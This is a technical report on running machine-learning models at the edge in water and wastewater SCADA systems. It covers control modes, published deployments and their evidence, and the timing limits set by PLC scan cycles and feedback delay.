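# Edge AI in SCADA systems for water and wastewater: reliability, fallback and human oversight

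## Water control systems and the place of edge inference

Water and wastewater utilities run their pumps, blowers and chemical dosing through automatic control systems, and some now add machine-learning models to those systems. Edge AI means running such a model on an edge computer, which sits at or near the equipment and does not depend on a remote data centre for each result. Each output of the model, such as a forecast, an anomaly score or a recommended target value, is an inference. The system may only show an inference to an operator, or it may use it to change a blower's speed within seconds. The consequences of a wrong inference depend largely on the conventional control system around the model. Utilities have decades of experience with conventional control but little with models inside it, so much of the evidence about failure comes from ordinary automation.

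### From the sensor to the operator

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a setpoint, or target value, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command.

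In a treatment plant the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed repeating cycle. A distant pump station may instead have a remote terminal unit (RTU), which does much the same work and reports to the control centre by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the software and communications that operators use to monitor and control all this. A central server requests readings from the field controllers at set intervals; NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. The readings go to the operators' screens and into the historian, a database of past readings, and the software raises an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range. Operators can also send new setpoints to the controllers. If the link to a pump station fails, they can no longer monitor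 it, but its controller normally keeps running its own program, a form of local control that water systems had long before anyone added models to them.

### Feedback and integral action

Many of these loops use feedback, meaning that the controller measures the result of its last action and uses it to choose the next one. In the aeration tank of a wastewater plant, for example, bacteria need oxygen to break down pollution. Blowers push air into the tank, and a probe measures the dissolved oxygen in milligrams per litre (mg/L). If the setpoint is 2.0 mg/L and the probe reads 1.5 mg/L, the error is 0.5 mg/L and the blowers should speed up.

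The simplest rule makes the blower speed proportional to the error, so the blowers would stop if the error reached zero. If the tank needs the blowers at 60% of full speed, and the controller commands 100% of full speed for each mg/L of error, the oxygen settles 0.6 mg/L below the setpoint.

Integral action removes this gap by adding up the error over time. With *e* for the error and two tuning constants, the command becomes:

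blower speed = K<sub>p</sub> · e(t) + K<sub>i</sub> · ∫ e(t) dt

While the oxygen is below the setpoint, the running sum grows and raises the blower speed. The sum stops growing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies the whole 60%. Many controllers add a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing. NIST lists this three-term method, called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, among the standard functions of a PLC.

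A loop of this kind will hold whatever setpoint it receives, even a poor one, and it relies on the probe reading even when that reading is wrong. If the blowers are already at full speed and the oxygen is still too low, the controller's running sum keeps growing. After the load drops, the controller keeps supplying too much air until the sum comes back down. Engineers call this integral windup and program limits to prevent it. The running sum also complicates a handover between controllers, because the new controller needs a sensible starting value.

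### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model is the usual way to map such a system. It ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. Purdue University produced the model in the early 1990s (SANS, *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*), and the ISA-95 committee made it an international standard in 2000 (Control, *Is the PERA model still pertinent?*, 2022). CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in the US and six other countries, gives examples of AI at each level. The table lists these examples alongside a water utility's equipment.

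| Level | What is there | Models at this level, after CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, blowers | Source of data for training and for spotting deviations |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models on some newer PLCs and edge controllers, for example for local anomaly detection |
| 2, local supervision | SCADA and operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
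| 3, site-wide supervision | Historian and site-wide operations software | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and corporate systems | Large language models and analysis of exported plant data |

An edge computer can sit in the same cabinet as a PLC, at level 1, and do work that belongs to level 2 or 3, so it has no fixed place in this scheme. NIST treats the edge as a logical layer whose physical location varies between installations. When judging risk, the computer's permissions matter more than its location. With read-only access to the PLC, it can only observe, but if it can write a setpoint, it takes over part of the supervisory job.

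### Why utilities put the model on site

Much of the case for edge computers comes from companies that sell them. Schneider Electric's *How edge computing and AI can revolutionize SCADA systems* claims that existing PLCs and RTUs lack the power and memory for advanced AI. A Schneider manager repeated the claim in *Getting the most from data on the edge* (2025), an interview in the trade magazine *Control*.

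Academic work supports the claim in part. *Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen earlier anomaly detectors, most of them for water treatment. Twelve ran on servers or graphics processors, and the comparison shows none running on a PLC. The team then built a small detector that reads ten sensor and actuator signals and looks for broken cause and effect, such as a pump running while the tank level does not respond. It ran on a Raspberry-based PLC with 4 GB of memory and occupied about 709 MB.

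The program's 709 MB is far more memory than a conventional PLC has, which is usually measured in kilobytes or megabytes. But a single-layer network of the size described has fewer than 2,000 weights, which would fit in a few kilobytes, and the program used almost as much memory on a laptop. Nearly all of the 709 MB is probably taken up by the general-purpose software around the model. Schneider's claim therefore seems right for large models and ordinary data-science software, but too strong for a small model compiled for the controller.

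Memory is one obstacle, and the design of PLCs is another. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes commercial PLCs as closed combinations of hardware and software that their makers design for predictable behaviour, and reports that AI enters mainly through engineering tools or vendor-specific interfaces. NIST puts the working life of much OT equipment at 10 to 15 years or more. A utility with PLCs halfway through that life will find it easier to add a separate device beside them than to replace them.

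High-frequency data is another reason to use edge inference. Vibration analysis on a pump may need thousands of samples a second. Sampling three axes at 10,000 samples a second each, with two bytes per sample, produces about 5 GB a day, while a SCADA system that polls one value every 5 seconds collects 17,280 numbers a day. It therefore makes sense to analyse the vibration on site and send only the result. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) reports such an arrangement on a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant, where the monitoring did not depend on a cloud connection. The sector is different, but the data problem is much the same.

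Weak network links to remote sites are another reason to run inference at the edge. Siemens' *Industrial Edge in Water and Wastewater*, another vendor document, claims that edge devices work reliably offline and save the bandwidth needed to connect scattered pump stations to a central data hub. The best non-vendor example is from Duisburg, Germany, where Singh, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *A Resilient Solution for Sewer Overflow Monitoring Across Cloud and Edge*, forecast the level in a basin that holds back storm flow from the sewers. When the network is up, a cloud model uses up to 72 hours of readings from sensors across the district to forecast 12 hours ahead. During an outage, a local model uses only the last 24 hours of the basin's own level readings to forecast one hour ahead.

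During the outage, the system still gives warnings, but only one hour ahead instead of twelve, and without taking rainfall into account. The outage was also simulated. The dashboard replays data from 2023 with forecasts computed beforehand, so the work demonstrates a design but does not test how it behaves in a real storm.

Some on-site AI hardware may still need an internet connection to function. CISA warns of this for OT devices with built-in AI and advises owners to ask vendors whether their products can run without one. Siemens' assurance that an edge device needs no change to the PLC program applies only to reading data. If the device also writes setpoints, someone has to decide what the PLC will accept from it, and that normally requires new PLC code.

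### Four uses and the harm a wrong action can do

Aeration attracts modellers because blowers use a lot of electricity and the load on the plant changes through the day. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, trained a model on two years of records from the Avedøre plant in Denmark, with 43% of the values missing. An operator could use it to compare aeration plans for the next 12 to 36 hours. In offline tests, its forecasts of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen stayed more accurate than assuming no change. If a model calls for too little air, ammonium passes through the plant to the river, where it uses up oxygen and can poison fish. Too much air wastes power and can carry oxygen into zones where bacteria need oxygen-free conditions to remove nitrate.

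Drinking-water plants add a coagulant, an aluminium or iron salt that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle or stay in the filters. A model can predict the required dose from the turbidity (cloudiness), temperature and chemistry of the raw water. Underdosing lets particles through, along with chlorine-resistant parasites such as *Cryptosporidium*. Overdosing can leave metal in the water and lower its pH, and a large overdose can stop the particles from clumping.

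Disinfection allows the least time to correct an error. If the chlorine dose is too low, pathogens may survive, and the water may be on its way to customers before laboratory results are available. If the dose is too high, the water can irritate or sicken people, and more regulated by-products form. Chlorine left in discharged wastewater harms life in the river.

Pumping models set when pumps run and how hard. In a sewer, a pump that stays off too long can send sewage into streets, homes or rivers. In a supply network, an abrupt stop can cause a pressure surge that bursts a pipe, and low pressure can draw contaminated groundwater in through cracks. How quickly harm occurs depends on the storage in front of the pumps. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) used a computer model of the network to study AI control of two drainage pump stations in eastern China. One station has a basin of 6,410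 m³ and the other 291 m³. If water arrived 0.5 m³ per second faster than the pumps removed it (a rate chosen here for illustration), the large basin would take about three and a half hours to fill from empty and the small one under ten minutes. The study's controller is an agent that runs on a large language model, a technology that CISA places mostly on business networks, away from pumps.

A leak detection model compares flows and pressures with the values predicted for that hour and usually alerts a person when they differ. A missed leak continues to waste water and may undermine a road, and a false alarm sends a crew to dig in the wrong place. Errors are more serious if the utility lets the model close valves, because a wrong closure can cut off customers or the water supply for fighting fires.

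### One error in three modes

From here on, this report uses one example with invented numbers. An edge computer at a wastewater plant reads an ammonium analyser every 10 minutes and writes a dissolved-oxygen setpoint between 0.8 and 2.5 mg/L, normally 2.0. A PLC adjusts the blowers to hold that setpoint. The ammonium target for the effluent (the treated water leaving the plant) is 2 mg/L.

Suppose the edge model misjudges the incoming load and outputs a dissolved oxygen (DO) setpoint of 0.8 mg/L when the tank needs 2.0 mg/L. In standard models of the process, the rate at which bacteria remove ammonium rises with DO roughly as DO / (0.4 + DO), although the constant varies between plants. This expression gives 0.83 at 2.0 mg/L and 0.67 at 0.8 mg/L, so the error lowers the removal rate by about a fifth. An error in the other direction, to 2.5 mg/L, gives 0.86, which changes the treatment very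 little and mainly raises the electricity bill.

In advisory mode, the figure of 0.8 appears on a screen, and the blowers do not change unless an operator accepts it. This protection depends on the operator having time to assess the figure and grounds for disagreeing with it, and both may be scarce during a night shift.

The example uses setpoint-writing mode, which control engineers call a cascade because one loop supplies the setpoint for another. Here the model replaces the outer loop. The PLC receives an oxygen setpoint of 0.8 and slows the blowers. Ammonium starts to climb and may pass 2 mg/L over the following hours. If more load then pulls the oxygen below 0.8, the PLC speeds the blowers up again. The tank therefore stays at the wrong oxygen level but does not run out of oxygen, provided the probe is sound and the blowers have spare capacity.

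Direct-control mode removes that floor because the model commands the blower speed itself, without a conventional loop in between. It sets the speed that would hold oxygen at 0.8 mg/L under the predicted load. If the real load is higher, the bacteria use oxygen faster than the blowers supply it, and no controller reacts until the next inference, up to 10 minutes later. If the oxygen falls to 0.1 mg/L, the expression gives 0.20, about a quarter of the normal removal rate. The remaining protection is an operator who notices, or an interlock, which is fixed logic or wiring that forces an equipment action when a stated condition occurs.

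CISA distinguishes more coarsely between passive systems, which recommend actions, and active ones, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators know of them. Setpoint-writing and direct control both count as active, but in the aeration tank the same mistaken inference would cut the treatment rate by a fifth with setpoint-writing and by three quarters with direct control.

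## What has been tried in operating plants

Few published accounts describe a trained model adjusting equipment at a working water or wastewater plant, and most come from the companies that built or bought the system. The three most detailed cover an aeration pilot in California, a predictive controller in Italy and a drinking-water works in South Korea. All three report savings, but none describes a failure or an operator overruling the model.

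### Real-time control in US funding records

US utilities have borrowed far more often for SCADA than for real-time control of any kind. EPA's *Investing in Intelligent Technology* (2024) covers 179 projects that drew on the Clean Water State Revolving Fund, which finances wastewater works, between 2013 and 2023. About 113 of them (63.1%) were for SCADA and two (1.1%) were for real-time control. The rest were for telemetry and meter reading.

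Even those two may not involve AI, because EPA's definition of real-time control includes any programmable controller that runs pumps, valves or dosing from remote sensor readings. EPA mentions no trained model in its example from Cincinnati, where level and flow sensors control gates in a sewer. The utility estimates that overflows at the outfall there have fallen by 61%.

EPA found the projects by searching its loan database for keywords, so it may have missed controllers that plants bought as part of larger upgrades. The count also leaves out work that utilities paid for in other ways. It therefore doesn't show how many plants use AI, but it suggests that many borrowers were still buying the SCADA layer that a model would need.

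### Aeration at San Jacinto Valley

Eastern Municipal Water District (EMWD), which serves nearly a million people in Riverside County, California, tested AI-assisted aeration with its equipment supplier at its San Jacinto Valley plant. The plant treats about 7 million gallons (26,500 m³) of wastewater a day. The public account of the test is a supplier's case study from October 2022, Rockwell Automation's *EMWD Uses Technology to Meet Sustainability Goals*.

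The model predicted the tank's oxygen demand from the wastewater flow and the ammonia load. It ran on site, in a controller with two cores for ordinary control and two further processors for the AI software, so the PLC and the edge computer were the same device. The model continually adjusted the response of the existing PID loop, so the loop moved the air valves before the oxygen strayed far from its setpoint. This is closest to setpoint-writing mode, since a conventional loop stayed between the model and the valves. But a bad output could also have made the loop sluggish or unstable, and Rockwell Automation does not describe any limits on what the model could change.

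The plant ran its old PID control for one month and the AI version for the next. Air flow fell by "as much as 31%", which is a maximum, not an average. Matthew Melendrez, a manager at the district, estimated that holding the oxygen closer to its setpoint would save 960 kWh a day. He expected to save another 1,370 kWh a day by lowering the setpoint, which the improved control made possible. Nearly 60% of the estimated saving depends on the lower setpoint.

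A well-tuned conventional loop might have allowed some of that reduction too. The old loop was a weak baseline, since operators usually stepped in every day and Melendrez said it "didn't really function". The pilot is decent evidence that the new arrangement worked better than the old one, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from repairing a bad loop.

Rockwell Automation also reports that staff no longer had to intervene in aeration and that less ammonia passed through the tank, but gives no figures for either. The district was still using the system when the case study came out.

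### Predictive control at Modena

The Italian trial used model predictive control, in which a controller forecasts the results of several possible actions, applies the best one and repeats the calculation a few minutes later. *Real-time Model Predictive Control of a Wastewater Treatment Plant* (Bernardelli, Gelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the test at Modena's municipal plant, which can treat the load of about 500,000 people. Bernardelli, Marsili-Libelli and colleagues (2020) published a journal version.

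The controller took readings every five minutes. Neuro-fuzzy networks, which combine if-then rules with neural-network training, forecast ammonium and nitrate more than 30 minutes ahead. A search procedure then tried a range of air flows and scored each one on the forecast nitrogen and the energy it would use. Extra penalties applied only when a forecast crossed a fixed nitrogen threshold, so the controller supplied more air when the load was high and saved energy when it was low. It output an oxygen setpoint and the percentage of time a recycle pump should run. For oxygen, it worked in setpoint-writing mode, as in the running example.

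The team also checked whether the model responded in the right direction. When they raised the oxygen by 20% in the model, predicted ammonium fell in 95.8% of cases. They attribute the spread in the responses to other process conditions. In the other 4.2% of cases, a controller acting on the forecast could change the air supply in the wrong direction.

It isn't clear how much of this ran at the plant. The text describes a controlling machine cabled to the PLC equipment, with an encrypted link to the offices of Energy Way, the company that developed the controller. But the diagram shows the internet between the plant and the AI engine.

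In the March 2019 comparison, air flow was 10.7% lower under the new controller, and the team estimated that electric power was 10.4% lower. Total nitrogen fell by 5.1% and nitrate by 7.6%, while ammonium, the pollutant that aeration is meant to remove, rose by 2.8%. This pattern makes sense, because bacteria with less oxygen turn less ammonium into nitrate.

The length of the comparison matters more than the percentages. The published plot shows the new controller running for 110 five-minute samples, about nine hours, between two periods under the old one. The caption for the averages refers to the same nine hours, although the text refers to an extended run. Because load changes through the day, comparing those nine hours with the hours before and after could show a difference even if the two controllers were equally good. The team's longer runs, including one of 12 days, show the controller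 following changes in load but include no conventional control for comparison.

The plant then adopted the controller permanently, which is probably better evidence of its usefulness than the percentages. Most of the authors worked for Energy Way or for Hera, the utility group that supported the research.

### Hwaseong and other Korean trials

K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, has gone furthest in letting models make decisions. Its Hwaseong works can treat 260,000 m³ of drinking water a day. K-water piloted its AI system there from January 2021 to April 2022 and had it in full operation by October 2024, according to a report by A1-HRD (2025), a training network of Asian water utilities whose members visited the site.

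*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes models for eight treatment processes that produce new outputs every one to five minutes. Most are fairly simple by current standards, such as random forests and boosted decision trees, and K-water trained them on one to three years of plant data. The models set valve openings, coagulant and chlorine doses, mixer speeds, ozone doses and the schedules for filters and sludge collectors.

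Operators used to test the water in the laboratory, consult reference tables and set the coagulant dose by hand, and responding to a sudden change took more than 30 minutes. Now a model sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, pH, turbidity and conductivity. Regression models then predict the dose, and the system applies it automatically and corrects it using later water quality readings. Shin does not explain what happens when the water fits none of the ten types.

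Hwaseong probably uses AI both to provide setpoints and to control equipment directly. A conventional controller can use a dosing rate as a setpoint, but K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* also describes the AI turning pumps on and off, which would be direct control unless other logic checks the command first. Neither account specifies such checks, or whether the models run at the works or in a data centre. Hwaseong is therefore good evidence of AI control, but it may not be an example of edge AI.

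The reported savings vary a lot. Shin reports a 4% cut in chemicals for the first trial, which ran in 2019 and 2020 and covered only the chemical process. K-water's web page claims savings of more than 4% on chemical costs and more than 5% on electricity costs. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the Blue Dot Network infrastructure certification scheme, reports 14% less chemical use and 10% less power. None of the three explains what it compared, so the larger figures could reflect a later period, a different baseline or a different method.

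Chemical savings are also a minor part of K-water's business case. Of the roughly $6.8 million a year that Shin attributes to the whole programme, $3.15 million comes from cheaper inspection and $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection. K-water planned to extend the programme to 43 works. The claim of "zero human error" in the slides does not cover how often the models were wrong. The site was still staffed in 2024, when the visitors recorded 25 employees working shifts in teams of four, with minimal involvement in the doses that the AI calculated.

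Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that another Korean team, at the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology, used seven models to predict coagulant doses every hour. The team tested each prediction in a simulated plant before the real plant used it, and still planned to try the system on other kinds of raw water. In wastewater, *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* describes autonomous aeration of a full-scale process for water with a high nitrogen load, and notes that little research has applied AI at full scale.

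### How far to trust the savings

These percentages measure different things: a maximum reduction in air flow at San Jacinto Valley, estimated electric power at Modena, and chemicals at Hwaseong. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead even when every meter is accurate.

If a plant's load drops by 10% from one month to the next, its air demand falls by roughly as much under any competent controller, a drop as large as the whole Modena saving. Temperature also affects air demand, because it changes how fast the bacteria work and how much oxygen the water can hold. Cleaning the air diffusers or recalibrating the oxygen probe just before the AI month may also cut the air flow, independently of the model. Rockwell Automation reports neither load nor temperature for its two months.

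The size of a reported saving can depend just as much on the control method that the AI replaced. In Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*, the company claims a 37.2% cut in blower energy from an in-house trial at a wastewater plant. According to the same article, plants mostly leave their blowers at a high level because adjusting them each time is difficult. An ordinary oxygen control loop would also save a good deal compared with that. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a 2026 review of plants that filter treated sewage through membranes, separates savings measured at full-scale plants from savings projected by simulations and pilots. The measured savings came from feedback control or from mechanistic control, which uses equations for the biology. The review warns that mixing measured and projected savings overstates how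 mature machine learning is.

Vendors also choose which plants to write about, so a supplier with ten pilots can publish only the best one, and readers can't know about the other nine. Setting success criteria before a trial partly limits this freedom. Isle Utilities' *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* reports that criteria were set in advance for a trial of AI aeration control in Rennes, France.

The best estimate of energy savings comes from *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026), an economics study of one AI aeration system at French wastewater plants run by a large water company. Plants adopted the system at different times, so the economists could compare plants that had switched with plants that had not, in the same season. They also used outages, when a plant lost its AI control but kept its tanks and blowers. Full-time AI control lowered electricity use by 5.4% and energy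 spending by 8.2%. These figures imply that the average price per kWh fell by about 3%, perhaps because the system moved some aeration to cheaper hours.

The French result may be closer to Modena's than it looks. Aeration accounts for nearly half of the electricity bill at the Californian district's plants. If the share is similar at the French plants, 5.4% of their total electricity is about 11% of what they use for aeration.

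This design accounts for weather and season much better than a comparison of two months, but its estimate could still be too high or too low. The company may have started with its most promising plants. Outages may not be random either. If the AI tends to drop out during storms or sensor faults, energy use would differ for reasons unrelated to the controller. Still, a utility planning an aeration project would do better to assume a saving of around 5% of plant electricity than a saving of 31% or 37% by any measure.

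### Models that stop short of control

Research has grown much faster than deployment. In *Machine learning in wastewater treatment*, Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen (2025) cite a count showing that yearly papers on AI for wastewater rose from under 100 in 2015 to over 600 in 2022, and they call much of the recent work "somewhat rushed". Their study models a pilot reactor in Norway but does not control it. Researchers also studied prediction at a working drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada.

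CCSS-RS, the simulator that Simethy and colleagues built from the Avedøre records, is meant only for advice. The data cover 906,815 time steps, 1 to 20 minutes apart. Its 6.9 million parameters would take up about 28 MB at four bytes each, and it simulates 1,000 steps in 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor. An edge computer could run it comfortably, so computing power is not the reason it doesn't control the blowers.

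Accuracy is a better reason. Over 10,000 test runs of 1,000 steps each, the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.696 across the five quantities the model predicts. For ammonium it was 0.82 mg/L, at a plant where ammonium normally ranges from 0.1 to 12 mg/L. That may be accurate enough to rank two very different aeration plans, but the error is large compared with the 2 mg/L effluent target in the running example.

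The test conditions also favored the model. The team used only periods with complete readings at all 1,000 steps, and 4.4% of the candidate periods qualified. When they compared alternative plans, they gave the model the actual later inflow, which an operator would have to forecast. Small changes in the planned oxygen setpoint changed the predicted ammonium by between −2.3 and +1.4, but nobody tested those plans in the real tanks.

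Work on chlorination is further from use in operating plants. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) describes neural-network controllers that set how much chlorine to inject at points across a supply network. The team trained a faster neural network to imitate EPANET, a standard simulator of water networks. They then generated many controllers, tested them on the fast model, kept and varied the best, and checked those on EPANET. They used the new EPANET results to train the fast model further. The controllers had to balance safe chlorine levels, even concentrations, low cost and smooth injection. They achieved better trade-offs than a reinforcement-learning method, which often settled on trivial behaviour.

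All of this work was done in simulation. Cognizant is right that an untested controller shouldn't experiment on customers, but its broader claim that nobody can experiment on a live water system is too strong, since K-water already lets models set chlorine doses inside its treatment works. A utility could also run the new controllers in shadow mode, recording their outputs without using them. Until one does, the evidence for their performance depends on how well EPANET represents a particular network, including its old pipes and faulty sensors.

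*Artificial Intelligence for Optimising Water Management and Control in Critical Infrastructures*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, develops reinforcement learning controllers for aeration. It uses operating data from the water company SUEZ, which brings this research a little closer to real plants.

### Proposals for language-model agents

Some companies and researchers now propose using agents, which are language models that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out. *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, a July 2026 Water Online article supplied by the vendor Xylem Vue, describes agents that coordinate a utility's business systems and take requests in plain language. Xylem Vue suggests using agents for advice first and adding automation as trust grows, with people approving critical decisions. The article is a sales proposal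 and reports no trial of an agent running a pump.

*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* instead has the agent write and install a fixed control program, which the equipment then follows without querying the language model at each step. The paper calls direct, real-time control by AI "fraught with risk". If the paper's approach worked at a plant, engineers could in principle test the program before it ran, which is much harder with a model that makes a new decision every few minutes.

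The demonstration was very small, however. An agent running on the language model DeepSeek V4 wrote programs for an imaginary sorting line, with three coloured lights on a Raspberry Pi standing in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The agent finished both versions of the task without human help, but a mistake would only have lit the wrong light. The drainage agent for eastern China has a more realistic task but has only controlled a computer model. None of these three proposals includes evidence of an agent acting on a live water plant.

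## Delay between measurement and action

A model's command depends on measurements that are already old when the pump or blower responds. Inference causes only part of this delay, and for slow processes such as aeration that part can be tiny. The rest comes from the analyser, the network and the PLC, and a faster edge computer doesn't reduce most of it.

### Adding up the delay

In the running example, the ammonium analyser takes a new sample every 10 minutes. The SCADA server collects the result at its next poll, up to 60 seconds later, and passes it to the edge computer. The result may then wait in a queue until the model is free. After the inference, the edge computer writes a new oxygen setpoint to the PLC, which reads it on its next pass through its program. The sum below allows 0.1 seconds for that pass and 1.2 seconds for the inference. The inference figure is the time one run takes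 on Simethy and colleagues' simulator.

The setpoint then applies until another replaces it. The table gives the age of the ammonium sample just before the replacement, when the information is oldest.

| Stage | Longest delay | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next ammonium sample | 600 s | 90.7% |
| Wait for the next SCADA poll | 60 s | 9.1% |
| Queue, if the model is idle | 0 s | 0% |
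| Inference | 1.2 s | 0.2% |
| Write and PLC scan | 0.1 s | under 0.1% |
| **Total** | **661.3 s** | |

The average age is about half of this, roughly 331 seconds, because most of the delay is waiting for the next event in a fixed schedule. A real analyser adds more delay because it has to pump the sample out of the tank, filter it and often wait for a chemical reaction.

A processor ten times faster would cut about one second from the 661-second delay, and moving the model from a data centre to the plant would save perhaps two seconds. An analyser that sampled every 2 minutes would reduce the delay to 181 seconds, and an edge computer that read the result directly from the PLC would avoid most of the 60-second wait for a poll. Running the model on site would make this loop only negligibly faster, so the reason to do it is that the network may fail.

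Inference time matters more when the model has to run many times. A controller that compared 50 aeration plans at 1.2 seconds each would need a minute for every decision. If one edge computer served 40 pump stations in turn at the same speed, the last station would wait 47 seconds before its inference began.

### The scan cycle and its watchdog

The last 0.1 seconds in the table is the PLC's scan cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The PLC first copies all its inputs into memory, so that the program works from a single snapshot of the plant. It runs the whole program and then copies the results to the outputs. Finally, it handles network messages, updates its diagnostics and resets a watchdog timer. A cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds (ms). If a reading changes just after the snapshot, the PLC doesn't read the new value until the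 next cycle, so its response can take nearly two cycles.

The watchdog is a countdown that the PLC has to restart on every scan. If the program runs too long, the countdown reaches zero and the PLC goes into a fault mode, according to *SoK*, a 2024 survey of PLC security by López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues. The PLC then normally stops running its program and sets its outputs to a preset condition, which for many outputs is off.

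This makes it risky to run a model inside the scan. If the model overruns the watchdog's limit, the PLC stops all its control loops, including the oxygen loop, and all its programmed interlocks. Only hardwired interlocks keep working. A shorter overrun does less harm but still delays every loop on that PLC.

Models with predictable running times are safer to run inside a controller's scan. An ordinary neural network of fixed size does the same number of multiplications every time, so engineers can measure its running time and leave a margin. A program that searches until it finds a good plan can take a different amount of time on each run, so it needs a hard limit on the number of steps.

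### Running a model in or beside the PLC

A PLC can run a small neural network within one scan. *ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022) describes a neural-network library written in Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages, so that a PLC can run a model without special support from its manufacturer. On a WAGO PFC100 PLC with a 600 MHz processor, each extra layer of 64 neurons added about 1.1 ms. The multiplications for one large layer, with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, took 52 ms, which is too long for a 50 ms scan even if the PLC does nothing else. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers cut that to 36 ms.

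TensorFlow Lite, a common library for small devices, ran equivalent networks 20 to 30 times faster than ICSML on a BeagleBone Black, a single-board computer. About a factor of two came from the tool used to time ICSML. Much of the rest came from the way PLC software compiles code, which favours predictable timing over speed. Most PLCs can't run TensorFlow Lite.

A model too large to run in one scan can spread its work over several. An image-recognition network run this way with ICSML on a BeagleBone Black, with a 90 ms scan, produced its output after 1.17 seconds, or 13 scans. The ordinary control program can still run in every scan, so the control loops keep working while the model calculates. The result reflects the state of the plant 13 scans earlier, which is no problem for ammonium but could be a serious one for water pressure.

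The same team also tested a complete application, a detector for cyberattacks on a desalination plant, using a real PLC and a simulated plant. Every 100 ms the model processed the last 20 seconds of two measurements, a total of 400 numbers. It has about 28,000 weights, so at the speeds measured on the WAGO it would take less than 10 ms to run. Yet it flagged an attack only 5 seconds after it began, because the 20-second window first had to contain enough abnormal readings. As with the ammonium analyser, nearly all the delay came from obtaining the data.

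The detector did not noticeably disturb the PLC's control of the simulated plant. Over 6,000 scans, average product flow was 19.18 tons per minute both with and without it. But 6,000 scans cover only 10 minutes of operation, and average flow is a poor way to detect an occasional long scan.

More recently, Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*, implemented four methods, including linear regression and a neural network, on a Siemens S7-1516, a common industrial PLC. Their own matrix multiplication routine was faster than Siemens' standard functions, and they judged the resulting cycle times acceptable. Their practical trial used a laboratory model of the heating in a 3D printer, so the finding supports running small models on PLCs in general but is little evidence of how a busy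 controller at a treatment plant would perform.

The alternative is to keep the model out of the scan, for example by running it as a separate program on the same industrial computer. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT Machine Learning offers further inference engine* (2021) describes a server of this kind, which accepts almost any AI model but runs only in "near-real-time". Beckhoff's two earlier engines run in hard real time, meaning the result has to arrive by a fixed deadline, but they accept fewer kinds of model.

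Another way is to add an accelerator module with a processor designed for neural networks. Siemens advertises one, the *TM NPU*, that sits beside an S7-1500 PLC and needs no extra PC. According to Zamora-Arranz and colleagues, it contains an Intel vision chip and only runs models trained elsewhere. *SeLoC-ML* (Ren, Dorofeev and colleagues, 2022) describes connecting it to a camera to sort objects on a conveyor belt. That study was about reducing engineering work, and its results don't establish how fast the module would run a model for a water plant, so a utility would have to time its own model on it.

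When the model runs in a separate program, on a module or on an edge computer, a slow inference need not delay the PLC's scan, and the PLC can keep controlling with the last setpoint it received. For most water uses this is better than running the model inside the scan, provided the PLC can detect when that setpoint is too old.

### Why delay destabilises feedback

A feedback correction that arrives late can make an error worse, because the error may already have reversed. Suppose the oxygen level in an aeration tank rises and falls in a regular wave. If the controller's response lags by half a cycle, it adds air when oxygen is high and reduces air when oxygen is low. If the response is also strong enough, each swing is larger than the last.

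Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full wave. They look at the crossover frequency ω<sub>c</sub>, at which a wave that travels once around the loop comes back the same size. The phase margin φ<sub>m</sub> is the extra lag that the loop can take at that frequency before the correction starts to reinforce the error. A delay of T seconds adds a lag of ω<sub>c</sub> · T radians, so the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate is:

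T<sub>max</sub> = φ<sub>m</sub> / ω<sub>c</sub>

A margin of 60 degrees is about 1.05 radians. A slow oxygen loop with a crossover frequency of 0.01 radians per second (rad/s) can therefore tolerate about 105 seconds of extra delay, and a pressure loop at 2 rad/s can tolerate about 0.5 seconds. At these limits the loop oscillates without settling, so a designer would allow much less. Half the delay would leave a margin of 30 degrees. The formula assumes a constant delay and a loop that responds in proportion to its input, which real blowers and valves only approximate.

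The 661-second delay in the running example is far longer than this oxygen loop could tolerate. It does no harm there because the PLC runs that loop itself on every scan, and the delay is in the model's outer loop. If the outer loop also starts with a 60-degree margin, this delay limits its crossover frequency to about 0.0016 rad/s, or one cycle every 66 minutes. With the average delay of 331 seconds, the limit is one cycle every 33 minutes.

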